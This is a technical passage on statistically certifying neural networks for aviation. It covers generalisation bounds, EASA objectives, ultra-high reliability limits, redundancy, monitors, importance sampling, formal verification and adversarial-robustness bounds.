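Suppose a network has a true exceedance rate of 3.5%, comfortably within the requirement. In a test of 10,000 cases, it will almost certainly fail under Hoeffding's inequality and pass under the exact limit. The choice of bound alone therefore determines whether the developers have to improve a network that was already good enough. They would need about 77,000 cases for Hoeffding's inequality to allow a measured rate of 4.2%.

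The choice of method matters much less with 100,000 cases, since both methods allow a measured error rate above 4%. If the bound is vacuous, no measured error rate is low enough to meet the requirement.

With Hoeffding's inequality, developers can calculate the margin ε from n and δ before they collect any data. The margin in the exact limit also depends on the number of failures, but developers can still calculate in advance that the network passes with up to 420 failures and write that number into the test plan.

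Independence is harder to achieve. The helicopter system takes five samples per second, and a descent from 10 kilometres at 140 knots lasts about 140 seconds, so fewer than 15 approaches would produce 10,000 samples. These samples would be far from independent. If developers count an approach as failed when any of its samples exceeds the threshold, they need at least 180 independent approaches with no failures to show that at most 5% of approaches fail.

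### Who sets δ, and how requirements share it

EASA's formula in LM-04 contains δ but gives no value for it. Dalla Corte assigns the choice of δ to the safety assessment and the calculation of ε to the team that develops the network. This division is sensible because the development team benefits from a larger δ. He points out that the choice of δ indirectly sets a requirement on the amount of data.

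Choosing a much smaller δ only slightly lowers the error rate a network must achieve in testing. With 10,000 cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, the highest observed rate that passes under the exact limit is 4.5% for δ = 0.01, 4.2% for δ = 0.0001 and 4.0% for δ = 0.000001. An authority could therefore demand much higher confidence without excluding many good networks.

Most systems have several requirements. The landing network, for example, could have separate limits for latitude and longitude. If a network must pass tests for all ten of its requirements, each test can use the full δ rather than a tenth of it (0.00001). A network that violates one requirement can be approved only if it passes the test for that requirement, which happens with probability at most δ, whatever the results of the other nine tests.

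Developers must divide δ if they use several upper limits together, because all the limits must then be correct at once. For example, they might add the limits for latitude and longitude to get a limit on the chance that either is wrong. Developers must also divide δ if they submit only the best of several results. However, splitting δ among ten exact limits lowers the highest passing rate only from 4.2% to 4.1%.

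### Limits for subgroups

An overall exceedance rate of 4% is an average, so the rate at dusk or in poor visibility can be much higher. Dalla Corte therefore adds a second requirement. Developers divide the operational design domain into groups before they select the network, then use the validation set to find the critical ones. In one version of the rule, a group is critical if its exceedance rate is at or above the 80th percentile of all groups. Developers then check the critical groups on the test set, without changing the groups further. For failures with major effects, the limit for each critical group is 7.5%, one and a half times the overall limit. If a group exceeds its limit, the developers must retrain the network or exclude those conditions from its use.

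This requirement has no ε. Dalla Corte explains that it is meant to find weak areas, not to guarantee the network's overall behaviour. He also worries that collecting more samples for small groups would make the data less representative.

Without ε, a small group can pass largely by luck. The smallest critical group in his illustration, flights at night with visibility below one kilometre, has 96 validation samples. If the test set also has 96, the group passes with seven failures, a rate of 7.3%. But at the confidence level of the overall requirement, the true rate could be as high as 22%. Even with no failures, the developers would need 119 samples to show that the true rate is below 7.5%.

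If developers weight the results, as in the foggy airfield example, they can test a critical group on extra samples without distorting the overall rate. This removes the concern about representativeness, so the subgroup requirement could use the same inequality as the overall one. The current subgroup requirement is a useful screening test but gives no guarantee for any group.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

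Developers convert the trained network to fit the aircraft's computer, so the network that flies differs slightly from the one they trained. Several EASA objectives cover this step. Under IMP-04, applicants identify every conversion and check its effect on behaviour and performance. Under IMP-06, they verify that the conversions haven't harmed the properties they established for the trained model. IMP-07 covers differences between the computers used for training and for the checks. Under IMP-08, applicants evaluate the converted model on the test set.

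IMP-08 offers the simplest solution to the margin problem. If the developers fixed the conversion before they saw any test results, the converted model is a fixed network, so they can apply the inequality to its own measured rate with no additional term. But if they adjust the conversion after a poor test result, they have used the test set to choose a model and need either a union bound or new data.

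Sometimes running the whole test on the aircraft's hardware is impractical. The developers can then add a term η for the share of inputs on which one model passes and the other fails:

R̂ ≤ p − ε − η.

Developers can estimate an upper limit for η without labels by counting how often the two models give noticeably different answers. For example, if the models disagree on 20 of 100,000 unlabelled inputs, the upper limit at δ = 0.0001 is about 0.04 percentage points. A good conversion therefore uses up very little of the margin, provided the developers check it on enough inputs.

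For numerical outputs, they can adjust the threshold instead. Suppose they can prove that the converted model's position estimate never differs from the original's by more than half a metre. If the converted model's error is above 20 metres, the original's error must then be above 19.5 metres. So if they count the original's failures using a threshold of 19.5 metres, the resulting bound also holds for the converted model at 20 metres.

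Dalla Corte instead asks that integration reduce performance by no more than the generalisation margin, ε. This uses ε twice, because the margin already covers the chance that the test made the network look better than it is, and that error may have used it up. A network with a measured error rate of 4.2% could have a true rate just below 5%, and a conversion that adds half a percentage point would then take it over the limit.

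### Tolerable hazard rates

A required rate such as 5% should ideally be based on the harm that a failure could cause. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe proposed connecting the two through the budget that safety engineers already give a system for dangerous random failures, known in railway engineering as its tolerable hazard rate. They argued that part of this budget must cover the AI's statistical errors. According to Cima and colleagues, the joint report by EASA and Daedalean, published the same year, discussed how generalisation guarantees, together with monitoring and filtering, would fit into a safety assessment.

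An invented example shows how a bound enters such a budget. Suppose wrong guidance may go undetected on at most one approach in 1,000. Hardware faults account for one in 10,000, which leaves 0.0009 for the network. If a monitor misses 2% of the network's failures, the network may fail on

0.0009 / 0.02 = 4.5% of approaches.

The developers subtract ε from this value, as before, instead of from the 5% chosen by judgement. Aviation requirements are normally rates per flight hour, which adds another conversion.

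The monitor's 2% miss rate is also measured, so it needs its own margin. If the monitor missed two of 100 network failures, the upper limit on its miss rate at 99% confidence is 8.1%. The network's permitted failure rate then falls from 4.5% to 1.1%. The monitor's margin matters far more here than the network's because the developers have only 100 failures on which to test the monitor.

The developers must also test the monitor on actual failures of the network. If they used ordinary images instead, they might miss a weakness that the monitor and network share, such as errors in low sun. EASA similarly asks applicants to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors.

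### Numbers or process evidence?

According to Dalla Corte, safety engineers normally treat only hardware as subject to random failures, and assume that a recognised development process makes software errors sufficiently unlikely. They could treat neural networks like other software, and ask for evidence of careful data collection, independent test sets and controlled training, without requiring a numerical margin.

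The main argument for this is that ε covers only one source of error. A margin of 2.2 points would not have covered the 11.7-point drop that Recht and colleagues found on new ImageNet images. A calculation at 99.99% confidence can also make a result look more certain than the data justify. A developer under pressure to reach the required number may choose a convenient threshold or test set. Only evidence about how the team defined the operating conditions and collected the data can address these problems.

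The guidance that EASA offered other aviation authorities in 2026 consists largely of questions, such as how applicants selected their data sets and how they linked the evidence to the safety assessment. EASA recommends that the effort be proportionate to the risk but sets no thresholds.

However, process evidence is weaker for a network than for conventional software, because reviewers can't trace a requirement to particular weights. Two teams can follow the same process and get networks with very different error rates. A numerical limit distinguishes between them and gives developers a reason to collect enough test data. Dalla Corte points out that an aircraft manufacturer could also ask a supplier to meet the limit before integrating the supplier's network into its own system.

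EASA's concept paper asks for both kinds of evidence, which seems right for the functions it currently accepts. With 10,000 independent cases and the exact limit, the margin on a 5% requirement is only 0.8 points, so developers who have the data have little reason to leave it out. But only the process evidence can show whether they have 10,000 independent cases from the operating distribution.

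## Very low failure rates: what testing cannot show and what can be added

The requirements in the previous section allow a network to fail in several per cent of cases, but on large passenger aircraft, a failure with catastrophic effects may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of even one such failure in 30 years at this rate. They don't find this limit unreasonably strict, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

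### From errors per image to failures per hour

Developers measure a network's errors per image, but aviation states its requirements per flight hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give the conversion. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

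1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp),

which is close to Ktp when that number is small. A camera that takes ten images a second supplies 36,000 an hour. The table converts the usual limits for large aircraft and adds the failure-free testing that the zero-failure rule, ln(1/δ)/p, requires for 99% confidence.

| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Limit per image | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
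| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 460,000 (53 years) |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 46 million (5,300 years) |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.6 billion (525,000 years) |

A network that errs on 1% of images gets 360 wrong every hour. Not all of these cause the landing aid to fail, because the software smooths its results over successive images. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they come in runs of 100 images, 360 wrong images make up only 3.6 separate events an hour. But smoothing works less well against long runs, because few correct images are nearby to outweigh the wrong ones.

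### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 1,400 years to fly 4.6 billion hours. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

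Engineers normally correct each fault they find during testing, and "reliability growth" models use the lengthening times between failures to predict how reliable the corrected program is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. For one of them, it predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five, the predicted time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

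Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a correction can introduce a new fault. This is a greater concern for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one error may change its answer to any other image.

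They also calculate what a long test without failures should lead an observer to believe. An observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has seen t₀ hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is still about 1%. The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is always one half, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing first.

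A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion about its success rate should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the probability that the next product falls short is still one in twelve.

Butler and Finelli consider whether testers could run the inputs faster than in real use. This works for a system that seldom acts. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed save no time. For an image network, getting a new, independent and correctly labelled image for every test is a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

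The same problem arises with cars at much higher failure rates. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. Under the zero-failure rule, if human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, developers need 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their cars do no worse.

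Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that crashes may be the more important measure. He reads their graph as showing that about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. He argues that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. But the crash rate puts a limit on deaths only if driverless cars crash in much the same ways as human drivers, and a million miles can't establish that.

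### Combining images and redundant channels

A system that fails only after several errors in a row seems able to reach a very low failure rate. Suppose the landing aid gives wrong guidance only if the network errs on five images in a row. If the network errs on each image with probability 1%, independently of the others, the probability of five errors is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

But suppose that on 0.1% of approaches something, such as low sun on a wet runway, causes errors on all five images. The probability of five errors is then at least 0.1%, ten million times higher. Using 50 images instead of five would not bring it below 0.1%.

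Engineers can also install several networks or programs and take a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate the failure probability for three versions that each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. The vote fails when at least two versions fail on the same run, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² if they fail independently. At one run a second, this is about 10⁻⁸ an hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be between zero and about 1%.

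John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Butler and Finelli report that far more of these failures coincided than independence would predict, enough to reject the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

Programmers can make the same mistake, but coincident failures don't require this. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are simply harder than others. The invented runway network errs on 30% of foggy images, which make up 2% of the total, and on 0.41% of the rest. Suppose five such networks err independently of one another in any given weather. The probability that all five err on the same image is

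0.02 × 0.3⁵ + 0.98 × 0.0041⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

This is about half a million times the 10⁻¹⁰ that their average error rates suggest.

Redundancy still helps. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using diverse versions gives somewhat higher reliability than using a single one. In the example, a system that fails only when five networks all agree on a wrong answer is 200 times better than one network. But developers have to measure the gain on the combined system, and 10,000 independent images without a joint failure show only that joint failures occur on at most 0.05% of images. Developers would not notice a rarer shared cause. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in ten million hours, which testers would probably not see in a hundred years.

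### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor checks the network's output and hands over to a fallback, such as the pilot or an automatic climb away from the runway, when it detects a failure. Let r be the share of approaches on which the network fails, m the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and b the probability that the fallback fails once it is needed. The probability of a dangerous outcome is then

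r · ( m + (1 − m) · b ).

With r = 1%, m = 2% and b = 1%, this is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the network alone. Developers must measure m on actual failures of the network, as in the previous section, and must do the same for b.

Each of the three numbers also needs an upper limit, with its own share of δ, and this removes most of the apparent saving in tests. Suppose the target is one undetected failure in a billion approaches, the fallback never fails, and the network fails in 1% of approaches (r = 1%). The monitor may then miss at most one network failure in ten million. To show this with 99% confidence, developers need 46 million network failures, all of them detected. Collecting that many takes 4.6 billion approaches, as many as testing the complete system directly.

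A monitor therefore reduces testing only if developers can easily produce realistic network failures, or have other evidence that the monitor works. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggest treating good development practice as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the probability that a component has no faults. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a simple monitor is perfect, and assume that an imperfect one misses every failure. The probability of an undetected failure on any one approach is then at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

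This multiplication is safer than the one for redundant networks. A monitor either has a fault or doesn't, and this is the same on every landing approach, so a hard image can't make both factors worse at once. The multiplication still requires the assessors' doubts about the network to be unrelated to their doubts about the monitor. "Perfect" also has to mean that the monitor detects every dangerous failure. A program that checks whether the estimated glide slope is within limits may match its specification exactly and still accept a wrong position that looks plausible.

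### Starting from prior evidence

Assessors usually know more about a new system than Littlewood and Strigini's observer does, because they know how its developers designed and checked it. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results, but this normally requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how probable every possible failure rate is. Nobody can justify that much detail about rates near one in a billion.

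Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessors state one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them. Suppose they believe with probability θ that the failure rate is at most g, which is stricter than the required rate h. After t hours without a failure, their confidence that the rate is at most h should be at least

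θe^(−gt) / ( θe^(−gt) + (1 − θ)e^(−ht) ).

In this worst case, a good system has a failure rate of g, the highest the belief allows, and a bad one has a rate just above h, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The table gives the failure-free hours needed for 99% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ an hour, when g is 10⁻¹⁰.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free hours needed |
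|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 billion |
| 90% | 2.7 billion |
| 95% | 1.8 billion |
| 98% | 0.8 billion |
| 99% | None |

These values aren't strictly comparable with the 4.6 billion hours of the zero-failure rule, because confidence here means a degree of belief about this system rather than a share of possible data sets. But they are similar in size unless the assessors are nearly certain beforehand. A million failure-free hours would raise a prior confidence of 90% to only 90.01%.

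The method helps more when the assessors believe that the system may be perfect. If they give this a probability of 90% and then see t hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is at most 2.6%, whatever the system's failure rate would be if it were imperfect, compared with 50% for the observer without an opinion. This argument is of little use for the image network, which is known to make errors. It suits a simple monitor or a conventional program better.

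*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, describes a similar approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without taking precautions, so developers can already make some claim about its safety, and the approach is to work out how much accident-free driving adds to that claim. The post reports that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Later work along these lines also allows for changes in the car or its use.

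### Simulating rare failures

Developers can also simulate approaches and make the dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality. This is importance sampling, which uses the same weights as the foggy airfield example. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in operation and q(x) their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate from N runs is

(1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

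Suppose the system fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. An ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to produce one failure. If developers instead draw the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on six, about half of the runs fail. They then give each failure a tiny weight to correct for the oversampling, and 10,000 runs estimate the failure rate with a standard error under 3% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.5 trillion runs for the same precision.

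This precision holds only for the simulated world. If the real disturbance has a standard deviation 10% larger than the simulated one, the true failure rate is 25 times higher. Developers would need very accurate measurements of the real disturbance to rule out such a difference. For a neural network that processes camera images, they would also have to show that it fails on rendered images as often as on real ones.

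Importance sampling can also miss a cause of failure. If the system fails at six standard deviations in either direction, a simulation centred on plus six practically never produces the failures at minus six. The estimate is then half the true rate, and the results give no sign of the error.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks the answers therefore matter more. A simulator is most useful for finding weaknesses and for producing network failures that developers can use to test a monitor.

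### Proofs over regions of inputs

Formal verification can prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a region, typically all images that differ from a given image by less than a set amount. If that answer is right throughout the region, the network can't make an error there. Let v be the probability that an input in operation falls into a verified region. All errors then come from the remaining inputs, so

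R = (1 − v) · R_out,

where R_out is the error rate outside the verified regions. Developers who draw all their test images from outside can multiply the usual upper limit by 1 − v. With v = 0.9, 4,603 such images without an error show that the true risk is at most 0.01% instead of 0.1%.

Developers get this gain only if they test on the unverified inputs. If they test on ordinary random images, the exact binomial limit doesn't improve, because the number of errors still depends only on R.

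*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) uses ordinary random test points but starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which leaves more room for improvement. In its example, a network gets 5% of 100 test points wrong, and the margin ε added to this error rate is 12.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. A verified region with a probability of 21% halves δ, the chance that the bound fails. The paper also states that the region would halve ε, but the table with this result repeats the values for δ. The paper's formula reduces ε by about 11%, which 26 more test points would also achieve.

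Their proof also has a gap, because it leaves out the effect of test points inside the verified region, which pull the measured error rate below the true risk. If a network is right on a verified half of all inputs and wrong on the other half, then with 100 test points and δ = 0.0001, their explicit bound fails for two test sets in 10,000, when it should fail for at most one. A certifier should therefore use the simpler calculation with tests outside the region.

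In either case, the benefit depends on v. Walker and Lomuscio estimate that a significant improvement requires a region with a probability of around 0.1, and they leave practical trials to future work. Verifying a region that probable would be difficult for camera images, because a new photograph of the same runway normally differs from an earlier one by much more than the small changes that verification covers. The collision-avoidance networks are much better candidates because they have only five inputs.

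To lower the limit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, the verified regions would have to contain all but one in 100,000 of the inputs met in operation. Developers would have to demonstrate this share, which takes about 460,000 random inputs that all fall into the regions. They would also need to know that the correct answer is the same throughout each region, which a proof about the network alone doesn't establish.

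### Bounds on errors under attack

An attacker can look for small changes to an image that make a network err, even if such changes almost never occur naturally. An ordinary error rate is a poor measure of this danger. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, bound the share of new images on which an attacker could cause an error with a change of at most a given size. They measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

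They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share a of the copies get the same answer, with a above one half, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(a)

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the value they used, an answer shared by 90% of the copies is safe against changes up to 0.64. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, this is a change of about 0.012 to each.

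The method then works as follows:

1. Choose the largest change r that the guarantee should cover.
2. Count a training image as correct only if the majority answer is right and safe against changes up to r. Count every other image as an error. This can overstate the attacker's success but, apart from sampling error, can't understate it.
3. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to this stricter error rate.

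Mustafa and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. They trained the priors on 50% and 70% of the training images. Without a learned prior, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing. They drew 300 sets of weights and used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

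For example, suppose 15,000 images remain for the bound, the stricter error rate on them is 10%, and the divergence from the prior is 100 nats. With δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a certified error under attack of 14%.

The 300 sampled sets of weights add further uncertainty. The paper contains two versions of the theorem. One divides the term for this uncertainty by the number of images, which gives a certified error of 15% in the example. The other divides it by the number of weight samples, which gives 21%. An applicant would have to use the higher figure, because testing more images doesn't make 300 weight samples more representative. The applicant could lower it by drawing more weight samples.

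A held-out bound is again simpler. If a fixed smoothed network has a stricter error rate of 10% on 10,000 test images, the exact limit is 10.7% at 99% confidence, apart from a small allowance for the noise samples. Smoothing also uses computing time in flight. Even with 100 noisy copies per image, a camera that takes ten images a second would require 1,000 network runs per second.

These guarantees cover the worst small change to an image, but they still average over images, and their values are percentages. They also don't cover fog or an unfamiliar airfield, which change an image by far more than r.

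### Asking less of the network

If no combination of methods can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators can approve a system on other grounds. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation does this for software. Its guidelines declined to set numerical limits for software errors because no available method could establish them with enough confidence, and prescribed good practice instead. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, while others defend the existing process on the grounds that 10⁻⁹ cannot be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini answer that anyone who claims one set of practices is better than another is making a claim about how often the approved systems will fail, and that probability is the natural language for it.

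*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

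Engineers can also design the whole system so that it doesn't depend on such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. A test of 46,000 independent demands without a failure can support the 10⁻⁴ figure at 99% confidence. However, by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to achieve 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B power station 20 years earlier.

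The same principle applies to the landing aid that only advises a pilot, since its worst failure is major rather than catastrophic. Even demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour requires 460,000 failure-free hours. A thousand light aircraft that each fly 200 hours a year would accumulate them in a little over two years, but only after the system has entered service. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with a less stringent requirement, and that society should then decide openly whether the risk is acceptable.
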